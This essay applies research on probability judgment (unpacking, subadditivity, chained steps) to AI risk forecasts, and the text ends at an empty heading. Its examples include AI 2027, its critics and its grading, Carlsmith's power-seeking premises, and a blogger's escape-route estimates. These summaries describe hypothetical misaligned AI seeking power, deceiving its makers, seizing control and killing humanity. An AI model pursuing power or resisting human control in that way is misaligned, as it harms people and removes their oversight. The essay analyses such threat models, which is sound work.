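Suppose someone gives "the company will delay its next AI model" a support of 20 and "the company will release it on time" a support of 60. They judge the probability of a delay to be 20/80, or 25%. They are then asked whether the company will delay the model "because of a lawsuit, a shortage of chips, a failed safety test or any other reason". This is the same event, since any delay has some reason, but the list may raise its support from 20 to 30, and the judged probability to 30/90, or 33%. If the list instead gave reasons for releasing on time, it could raise the support for that outcome from 60 to 80 and lower the judged probability of a delay to 20/100, or 20%.

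Psychologists call this kind of listing *unpacking*. It can remind people of cases they had overlooked and draw their attention to cases they already had in mind. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare it to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the map gets more detailed.

The formula also predicts when a set of judgments will add up to more than 100%. With only two possibilities, the two judged probabilities share the same denominator and must add to 100%. With three, people judge each one against the other two lumped together as a vague "something else". Suppose each outcome has a support of 20, but any two lumped together get only 30 because nobody has listed them. Each outcome then gets 20/50, or 40%, and the total is 120%. This is called *subadditivity*, meaning that people give the whole a lower probability than its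 parts add up to.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested these predictions on doctors and medical students. In one problem, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read the same description of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put an average of 50% on "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two other diseases. They put a total of 69% on those three diseases and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

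In another problem, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each judged one of four possible outcomes:

- The patient dies during this hospital stay: 14%
- He survives the stay but dies within a year: 26%
- He lives for between one and ten years: 55%
- He lives for more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the averages add up to 164%. When medical students in Toronto read the same case and estimated only the chances that the man would survive his stay or die during it, their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that people overestimate whatever an experimenter asks about, because then this total should also have been too high.

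It isn't always clear which description gives the better answer. All four Tel Aviv groups gave estimates above the frequencies reported in the medical literature, so naming an outcome made those judgments worse. The Stanford case had no known answer, but the reminder surely helped any doctor who had forgotten about appendicitis. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at the same level of detail. For an AI scenario, this means comparing the story with several equally specific ways it could fail to happen, rather than with a bare "it doesn't happen".

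Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied people whose job includes estimating the probability of scenarios. When someone is lost in the wilderness, planners divide a search area into segments and estimate the chance that the person is in each one, or outside the area in what they call the "rest of the world". Hill gave 32 men with planning experience a map and a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. They first estimated the chances that he was inside and outside the area. Half then judged five segments, while the other half judged five routes by which he could have left the area. Afterwards, everyone gave the two overall estimates again.

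The planners who considered the exits started with an average estimate of 19% for the rest of the world. Their estimates for the five exits added up to 72%, but their final estimate for the rest of the world was only 22%. Those who considered the segments started at about 81% for the search area, gave its segments a total of 107%, and finished at 85%. Despite their long experience, 25 of the 32 planners gave the parts a higher total than they had first given the whole, but only 11 raised their estimate of the whole afterwards.

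Unpacking therefore affected the sum of the parts much more than it affected anyone's overall belief. Similarly, if an analyst asked people for the probability of each route to an AI disaster and added up the answers, the total could be several times the probability the same people would give for the disaster itself, and could exceed 100%.

Underestimating the unlisted possibilities can also delay a rescue. When a search finds nothing, planners revise their figures by Bayes' rule. Suppose searchers cover the whole area with a 70% chance of finding the hunter if he is there. If the planners began with a 20% chance that he was outside the area, a failed search should raise it to 0.20 / (1 − 0.70 × 0.80), or 45%. If they began with 10%, it rises only to 27%, and they may go on searching the wrong place. Hill writes that the most common reason for failing to find a lost person in reasonable time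 is that the person had left the search area and the planners were too slow to extend it. He suggests having half of a planning team list the ways the person could have got out.

### Lists that lower belief

Support theory in its original form allows unpacking to raise the judged probability of a hypothesis or leave it unchanged, but never to lower it. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports a case where unpacking lowered it. In the study, 162 students answered questions such as how likely it is that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old, hates some types of pets. Other versions replaced "some types of pets" with "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". The three questions describe the same event. Across the problems, the average judgment was 56.2% with no example and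 57.3% with a typical one like tarantulas, but 44.6% with an atypical one like horses.

Other students studied a list of words that included the tarantulas or the horses, supposedly for a memory test, and then answered the question with no example in it. Their estimates averaged about 55% with either list. So the unlikely example lowered estimates only when it was part of the description people were judging, not when they just had it in mind.

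This happens because people think of a category through a few typical members. Naming a typical example doesn't change which members they think of, but an untypical one displaces some of them, and if it also seems unlikely, the whole category seems less likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) confirmed the pattern with a wider set of questions in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, where typical examples had no effect and untypical ones lowered the estimates. For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". An untypical example can still raise the estimate if it seems more likely than the ones it displaces.

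Varied examples also led to higher probability estimates overall than similar ones in four experiments with 1,115 participants. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports these experiments, which matched the examples for how typical and how likely they were. One problem was about an Italian businessman who might travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Another version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. The researchers suggest that varied examples bring more of the category to mind. A writer who lists three versions of the same AI accident may therefore persuade readers less than one who lists three different kinds of accident.

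Detail can also lower belief by making a description more complicated. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that unpacking an event into specific cases often makes it seem less likely, especially when those cases were already easy to think of. A list of obvious cases doesn't remind people of anything new, but it makes the event feel less simple, and people take this as a sign that it is unlikely. This may be one reason why adding causes doesn't always make a forecast more convincing, especially when readers had already assumed them.

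### Lists with a number beside each cause

People may lower their estimate even when they know the correct total. In an online experiment in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022), 390 people read that everyone has a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a newly discovered infection. One group then read that a single kind of flea accounted for the whole 58%. A second group read about seven kinds of flea that can cause the infection. A third group read about the same seven, with a probability for each, such as 8%, that together added up to 58%. Everyone then rated how likely the infection was on an unnumbered slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". The researchers scored the slider from 0 to 100 and analysed the answers of the 376 people who passed an attention check.

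| What people read in addition to the 58% total | Average position on the slider |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea | 56.2 |
| Seven kinds of flea, no separate probabilities | 61.1 |
| Seven kinds of flea, each with its probability | 47.9 |

The list alone raised the perceived likelihood, as support theory predicts, but adding a small probability to each item lowered it well below its level without a list. The pattern was the same when 601 people read about a medicine with a 58% chance of causing headaches. Perceived likelihood averaged 59.3 with no list, 65.8 with a list of the proteins involved, and 53.9 when the list gave a probability for each protein.

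Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that people combine the probabilities of causes by something closer to averaging than adding, so a set of low numbers makes the outcome seem unlikely and affects how people judge the total. In one experiment, some people read that a medicine gives 70% of users a headache through one protein. Others read that it gives 70.001% of users a headache, 70% through one protein and 0.001% through another. The second group rated a headache less likely, at 6.9 on a ten-point scale compared with 7.5 for the first group, even though the risk they read about was slightly larger. When other people saw only the two totals, they rated them about equally.

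The effect also appears when the outcome is good and when there are only two causes with substantial probabilities, such as 46% and 40%. It doesn't seem to come from people thinking that all the causes must happen together, since participants in several experiments had to confirm that one protein was enough or that no user would be affected by more than one.

The largest gap came from a claim that too little vitamin B12 harms the immune system in 96% of people. The average was 79.3 for those who read about one protein and 54.3 for those who read a list of 21. But readers of the long list had to add up 21 figures to reach 96%, so difficulty with the arithmetic may explain part of the gap. Of these readers, 43.5% asked where to buy the vitamin, compared with 50.5% of the others.

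Because the slider had no numbers, an average of 47.9 doesn't mean that people believed the chance was 47.9%. They may have accepted the 58% and felt that it was small, but that feeling still affected what they chose to do. If a writer argues that an AI disaster could happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 6%, the total risk is 60%, but readers may be less worried than if they had seen only the 60%. They may be more worried if the writer lists the ten ways without the separate figures.

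### An extra step between cause and effect

These lists all contain alternative cases or causes, whereas a scenario is a chain of steps. In the study that comes closest to testing a chain, adding a step lowered belief. Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolating causal mechanisms*, gave people data about a cause and an effect. Some then learned that the cause produces the effect directly, and others that it does so through an intermediate step. In all seven experiments, people judged the effect less probable given the cause when they knew about the intermediate step, although the data were identical. The paper calls this the "paradox of knowing more".

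Suppose records show that 80% of companies that cut their safety testing have a serious accident within a year. An investigator then discovers that the cuts let a fault go unnoticed, and the fault causes the accident. The figure should stay the same, because the fault was already present in the cases that produced it. If accidents happen only through such faults, the probabilities of the two links must multiply to 80%. For example, the probability of an unnoticed fault after the cuts might be 90%, and the probability of an accident after such a fault about 89%. Stephan and colleagues think that people often confuse discovering a mechanism that was always there with adding a new part to a simpler system, as if the fault were one more thing that now had to happen.

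This may help to explain the multiple-stage fallacy. An analyst who splits a familiar process into stages can come to see each stage as a new obstacle and give it a probability that would be too low even for the whole process. The comparison is limited because the people in these experiments had data on the overall link, and nobody has such data for an AI system taking over a company's research. When the overall probability is unknown, breaking the process into steps may show that the first guess was too high. But under the chain rule, describing the steps is not in itself a reason to lower a well-founded overall estimate.

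In three studies, *Unpacking estimates of task duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) found that listing parts of a task can raise, lower or not change people's estimates of how long it will take, depending on how typical the parts are and where they come in the sequence. Naming a long, untypical part, for example, made people expect the task to take longer. Durations follow different rules from probabilities, but this is further evidence that adding steps does not by itself determine whether an estimate rises or falls.

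### What decides the direction

Whether a change in belief is a mistake depends on whether the writer has added a step to the scenario, which can't make the scenario more likely, or another route to its outcome, which can't make the outcome less likely. The doctors, the search planners and the people who read about fleas were all judging cases or routes, so their results apply most directly to arguments that an outcome could come about in many ways and are weaker evidence about how people judge a long story.

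Adding a step or a route seems most likely to raise belief when it gives a good reason that the reader had overlooked. In a study of jury trials, people thought a trial was more likely to end in "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to "not result in a guilty verdict", perhaps because many had forgotten about hung juries. Adding a typical cause that everyone already has in mind does little, and may lower belief by cluttering the description. Adding a weak and untypical cause is likely to lower belief.

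Adding a causal step to a story can raise or lower belief in it. In the 1983 forecasts, an invasion of Poland gave people a reason to expect a diplomatic break that they might not otherwise have been able to picture. In the experiments by Stephan and colleagues, people already had evidence that the cause led to the effect, and the extra step apparently seemed like another place the process could fail. If so, a causal step should raise belief most when readers can't see how one event would lead to the next, and lower it when they already accept the connection. No experiment described here compared the two situations directly.

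Showing the probability of each route lowers belief in an outcome with several routes, but the same habit of averaging could raise belief in a chain of steps. The average of ten routes at 6% each is far below their total, while the average probability of several likely steps is far above their product. People who drift towards the average would underestimate the outcome and overestimate the chain, much as Fischhoff's participants did with their spinners. Karmarkar and Kupor tested only routes, so it is still a guess that printing a probability beside every step would make a scenario more convincing than it should be.

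## AI 2027 and the probability of a published scenario

The stories in these experiments were mostly a sentence or two long. A published AI scenario can run to tens of thousands of words, and its authors usually know far more about the subject than its readers. Perhaps the best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) released on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks.

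AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever firm leads in AI. In early 2027 its AI systems take over most of its programming, and China steals its leading model. The systems then improve their successors until, by the end of the year, they reach *superintelligence*, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the systems are *misaligned*, meaning they have goals their makers didn't intend. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems come to run companies and governments, build a robot economy, and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its systems turn out to have the right goals.

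### How the authors wrote it

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation as if it were real, and on comments from more than 100 people. No particular ending was planned, and the first one reached was the race. The slowdown ending was added later to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

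Eli Lifland, another of the authors, said in an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. On the main points, such as whether the AI systems end up misaligned and how far governments get involved, they wrote what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in many details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, nobody can predict what goals a future AI system will have, but they had to choose some for the story. They gave their systems a desire for things useful for almost any goal, such as power and resources. Lifland recalled giving that answer a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%".

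The authors also published supplementary forecasts of computing power, timelines and AI goals. Lifland said that the story's computing figures came from these forecasts, as did most of its account of AI goals. But the timeline forecasts mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. A reader could easily assume that the whole story came from the forecasts.

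### A story made of likely steps

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), admires AI 2027 and agrees with much of it. But in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* he argues that its method, which he describes as imagining the most plausible next step each time, makes events go too smoothly. People who plan a building project this way run into the planning fallacy, because they picture each stage going normally and leave no time for the problems that will probably come up at some stage. Harms lists a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan and sudden new regulations as events that could affect AI companies. Some surprises would speed AI up, but he thinks they can't speed it up as much as others can slow it down.

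To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a company has to get through ten stages, each with an 80% chance of taking three months and a 20% chance of hitting trouble and taking a year. A writer who picks the likelier option each time will describe ten smooth stages and a finish after two and a half years. That is the most probable single sequence, but its probability is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). The median completion time is four years, with two stages running late.

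Four years is also the most likely finishing time in this example, even though the most likely sequence takes two and a half years. Only one sequence has no late stages, but 45 have exactly two, and together those 45 have a probability of about 30%. So a story built from the most likely steps can finish earlier than both the median and the most likely finishing dates. If stages ran early as often and by as much as they ran late, the story would still have too few surprises, but it wouldn't be too fast.

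Lifland is aware of the problem. He gave the example of a writer who thinks that some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The writer will leave it out of every month, since it probably won't happen in any given one. But over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 60%, assuming the months are independent. The authors tried to correct for this, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprises. But any particular surprise is very unlikely, so including it makes the scenario easier to criticize. Harms similarly writes that adding a few strange events would make the story's overall strangeness more realistic but its specifics less so.

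### Which date the authors believed

When the authors started writing the scenario, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. His median was later by the time they published, but according to Lifland, basically everyone on the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. The authors wrote in the first footnote that their medians were "somewhat longer" and that the scenario showed "something like our mode" (a participant quotes the footnote in the online discussion *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*).

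Many readers missed the footnote. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, AI 2027 added a note to its introduction clarifying that the authors didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. One author had already conceded to a critic that the original release should probably have made their uncertainty clearer.

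The same author said the story had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a 20% chance that AI would move at least that fast. This is consistent with 2027 being the single most likely year, since most of the probability can lie after the peak. Harms found the same pattern on Metaculus and Manifold, two sites that combine many people's forecasts. Both sites' curves for AGI peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031.

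Harms predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 and conclude that its timeline had been too fast, because some unlikely event it left out had happened. He wished AI 2027 had made this point more prominently, though that is hard to do in a work with a year in its title.

### Whether anyone gave the whole story a probability

In their introduction to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story their "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". They give no probability for the sequence as a whole. When the AXRP interviewer asked Lifland whether readers should treat the story as a plausible future, the most likely one or the median one, he answered separately for different parts of it.

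A rough calculation can use the authors' own estimates for those parts: 20% for progress at least as fast as in the story, 20% for the AI systems having the goals described (the top of Lifland's range), and 50% for misaligned AI killing all humans. Lifland put that last chance below 50%, though he said that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Multiplying 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.50 gives 2% for a future with the pace, the goals and the deaths in the race ending. The theft by China, the vote and the method of killing would all reduce it further. The authors gave these numbers on separate occasions and not as conditional probabilities, so the true product of their beliefs could be several times higher or lower. But it would be hard to get from these figures to a probability most people would call likely.

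None of this implies that AI 2027's writers were dishonest, and it is weak evidence about the outcome. They think that the danger is very large. In the introduction to their next scenario, they write that AI 2027 predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power" if the race continued. Many other sequences of events would also fit that much broader claim. Other researchers also tend to give probabilities for outcomes. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two examples. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. Someone could agree with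 both figures and still think events are very unlikely to follow AI 2027.

The next scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, was *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" and says it isn't its best guess about the future. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in a post also called *AI 2040*, which gives no probability that governments will adopt the plan and describes it only as "plausible enough to aim for".

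But AI 2040 does predict the *effects* of the plan. It is therefore a conditional forecast, which deliberately omits the first factor of the chain rule. If a reader gives the agreement between the two countries a 5% chance, the complete story can't be more than 5% likely, but this is no objection to the predictions about what would follow from an agreement. For the same reason, a reader who finds those later events convincing has learned very little about whether the agreement will happen. Readers could easily forget this during the story, since the agreement reads like any other event in it.

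### Objections to the dates

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's timelines. The model forecasts when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version extends a trend in AI systems' *time horizon*, measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need to do them.

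AI 2027's timelines forecast gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In the central case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many add up to only 4.5 / 0.10, or 45 months. The time horizon on this curve therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. Titotal pointed out that this would be true even if AI systems could currently only do tasks that take a person a nanosecond. Many other curves also fit the same few data points. Titotal's critique showed six, which put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

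The reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepts the point about the six curves but defends the accelerating one. An AI system better than people at everything could complete any task a person could, however long, so by METR's definition its time horizon would be infinite. The horizon can only reach infinity in a finite time if it grows faster than an ordinary exponential. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but not a reason to prefer 45 months over 90.

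The authors also corrected several mistakes. One bug that titotal found would by itself have moved the model's median by nine months. They also fixed problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small improvements of their own. Together, these changes moved the median in this version, using Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors call this a substantial change but note that 30% is still a lot. They also argue that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to go to law school, and that intuition with a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

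That seems right for somebody choosing a career. But titotal also objected to pairing the forecasting model with a gripping story, because casual readers might take the graphs as a sign that the whole story rested on solid evidence. The model only forecasts when one early milestone will arrive, so even a perfect version would provide no support for the stolen AI model, the vote or the killing. An error in an early step also carries through to everything after it. If the probabilities of the later steps given the earlier ones stay the same, cutting the chance of the first milestone from 55% to 30% cuts the probability of the whole dated story by almost half.

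### Objections to the ending

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios tend to spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only "two or three vague paragraphs" on the killing. His main example is AI 2027. In the passage that Wennerberg quotes, AI systems infect almost everyone with biological weapons, trigger the weapons with a chemical spray, hunt down the survivors with drones and scan the victims' brains, all in about 60 words. Kaveh finds superintelligence believable, but he doubts that it could move so much material around the world so quickly, or prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

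Lifland answers, in effect, that the method doesn't matter much. By 2030 in the story, AI systems run everything, and people have followed their advice for years. He considers the result "overdetermined" by then, with biological weapons as one possible mechanism among others. In risk-modelling terms, he treats the last step as disjunctive. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out the details, since adding them would make the story less probable without making the outcome more probable.

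Readers still have much less to check in the step with the most at stake. A long and careful account of 2025 to 2027 adds no support to a short account of 2030. Lifland also seems less sure of this step than the tone of the story suggests, though for a different reason from Kaveh. He thinks the systems could kill everyone but might not, because keeping people alive would take very little of their resources. The last step is essential if the outcome in question is extinction. But the story has already reached permanent loss of human control in late 2027, so for that outcome Kaveh's objection applies only to the parts of the earlier account that depend on moving things in the physical world.

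### The record so far

AI 2027 contains many predictions that people can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, did this in February 2026 for the part of the story set in 2025. They estimated that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the pace in the story, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%. These are the authors' own grades, but they published the individual predictions and results, which were quite uneven:

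| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The overall figure depends on how the measures are combined. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% in February, with a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse guide. Time horizons were slightly ahead of schedule compared with the authors' model, but at 66% of the expected pace compared with a graph they had published by mistake.

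In AI 2027, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that adjustment the period would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. At that time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

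Both then moved back towards the original story. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Their timelines became slightly shorter again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). A much bigger change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that around 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, this would put AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of the story. They now all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. The term means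 a system so useful that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give it up.

AI 2027 may turn out to have the right year, even though its authors' median forecasts were later and for much of 2026 it seemed too fast. The implications for the rest of the story are less obvious.

Part of the effect is arithmetic. If a scenario has five steps at 80% each and the first two happen, the probability of the whole scenario rises from 33% to 51%, because only three uncertain steps are left. Each of those steps is still at 80%, and would become more likely only if the early steps were evidence for it.

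The events of 2025 support AI 2027 only to the extent that they were less likely on other views of the future. Many people who expect AI to develop gradually also expected coding agents to improve and revenues to grow. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a view like that of AI 2027, on which the events of 2025 were 90% likely, and an 80% chance to a gradual view, on which they were 70% likely. By Bayes' rule, those events should raise the 20% only to about 24%. METR's estimate is much better evidence than the revenue figures because it bears on whether AI is speeding up its own development, which drives the rest of the story and is less likely on a gradual view.

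The later steps also require different kinds of knowledge. Kokotajlo has a good forecasting record. In a scenario from August 2021, he predicted large restrictions on AI chip exports, training runs that cost $100 million, and models that reason step by step in writing, though he also got many things wrong. This is a reason to trust him on the technology and the policies around it, but less of a reason to trust him on what a superintelligent system would want or what a committee would decide in an emergency, because nobody has a record of predicting such things.

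Anyone grading AI 2027 also has to decide what the scenario claimed. Lifland and Kokotajlo grade how close the story was to events and how fast events are moving compared with its timeline. This is more informative than saying the scenario failed in mid-2025, when its first number was wrong, because every detailed story fails by that standard, including those that turn out to be useful. But it tests whether something like the scenario happens, which is much more probable than the scenario itself.

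### What the story does to readers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment or survey that measured people's beliefs before and after they read a scenario like this. The idea that such scenarios inflate belief is therefore an inference from studies of elections, heart attacks and imagined encounters, and it could be wrong for AI scenarios.

The way AI 2027 was written gives the inference some support. Its authors hoped that a story would feel more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and Lifland thinks it often did. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. But the scenario also gave readers real information about AI, some of it new to them, so part of any increase in their belief would have been justified.

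Lifland said that AI 2027 has a second ending partly to avoid seeming too confident. Hirt and Markman found that explaining a second outcome reduces the effect of explaining the first, so the second ending might make readers less sure of extinction. But the endings share everything up to late 2027 and both lead to superintelligence, so readers get no alternative to the intelligence explosion. That would take a story that branches off earlier, perhaps with progress stalling in 2026. titotal entered a scenario called "Slopworld" in AI 2027's contest for rival scenarios, but didn't present it as a forecast.

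Some readers may even become more sceptical. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why people who protest against data centres have so little to do with people who fear extinction, and the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalyptic stories a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound more powerful than they are. It seems to Wennerberg that hardly anyone outside a small community takes such predictions very seriously. This is one blogger's experience, but it suggests that a vivid ending could make readers believe a scenario less than they did after its earlier steps.

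An experiment could separate these effects fairly easily. Some people would read the full scenario, some only the facts and trends it relies on, and some an equally detailed story in which AI progress stalls. Everyone would give probabilities for the same outcomes before and after reading, along with conditional probabilities for the main steps. If the first group's probabilities rose more than the second group's, the difference would be due to the story.

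### The case for writing scenarios anyway

AI 2027 compares its scenario to war games about Taiwan. Nobody expects a war to follow the game, but the players notice problems they would otherwise have missed. Writing out a complete future can also show the writer that something is less likely than it seemed. Lifland said the team tried for some time to write a slowdown ending that would work even if making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic, because the political assumptions were too hard to believe.

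*AI 2040* turns this into a test for policies, called "scenario scrutiny". Anyone who proposes a plan should try to write a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds. It argues that most AI policy proposals would fail this test, because writing the story would expose difficulties and side effects that the proposals gloss over. Larsen (2026) adds in *Plan A* that an abstract plan is hard to evaluate because it is consistent with many possible futures and doesn't work out the trade-offs in any of them.

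The details that make a concrete scenario improbable also let people check it later and find out where it went wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade AI 2027 after ten months because it contained numbers and dates. A warning that AI "could become dangerous within a few years" would have given them almost nothing to grade.

These benefits don't require anyone to believe that the story will happen, and several grow with the number of stories. Larsen would like many competing scenarios, some predicting what will happen and others recommending what to do. With enough of them, readers could see which outcomes recur under different assumptions and would be less likely to treat the first detailed future they read as the only one.

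## AI risk arguments that multiply their steps

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave no probability for AI 2027 as a whole. Other writers on AI risk list the steps their conclusion needs, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. This lets readers see which step they disagree about. But the result depends on how the writer divided up the argument, and critics think the method usually makes dangers look smaller than they are. Three published calculations came to about 5%, 2.6% and 0.4%.

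### Six premises for a catastrophe by 2070

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from practically everyone by 2070. It multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The argument is about AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or military strategy. These systems make and carry out plans and understand what power over people would do for them.

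| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
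| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's reasons show that he tries to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the fourth premise could easily hold without the fifth. But he also thinks that a world which has let AI systems do that much damage is already in serious trouble. His 40% for the fifth premise takes both points into account.

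In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but modest increases would be enough. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the product, and few people could confidently choose 40% over 46%. When Carlsmith tried low and high inputs, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

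He warns that such calculations can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones, and they may be reluctant to call any premise very likely, so that every extra premise lowers the total. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, as he more or less admits, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep the versions consistent. It would be a better test to ask someone who had never seen the six-premise version.

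The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity even if there were no strong incentive to. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for cases like this. By the law of total probability, he therefore gives this kind of catastrophe only a 1% or 2% chance if any of the six premises fails. That fits his remark that he would then feel much less worried, at least about the next half-century. A critic who thinks this chance is too low has to say which other routes to catastrophe Carlsmith is underestimating.

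### Five ways to escape

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He gave probabilities for five ways that humanity might escape, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed. Harms wrote a reply to the review and checked his understanding of the five with its author:

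1. Nobody ever builds AI systems that could decide to seize power: 10%.
2. Ordinary training makes such systems safe enough: 70%.
3. Better safety methods work where ordinary training failed: 70%.
4. People catch the systems doing something frightening, shut them down and ban them until they know how to make them safe: 60%.
5. The systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity: 20%.

Catastrophe follows only if all five fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger still thinks his readers are much more likely to die in such a catastrophe than in a car accident, and he wants the world to do far more about it. His estimate is further from Carlsmith's than it looks, because it covers the whole future while Carlsmith's stops in 2070.

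### Ten steps to transformative AI

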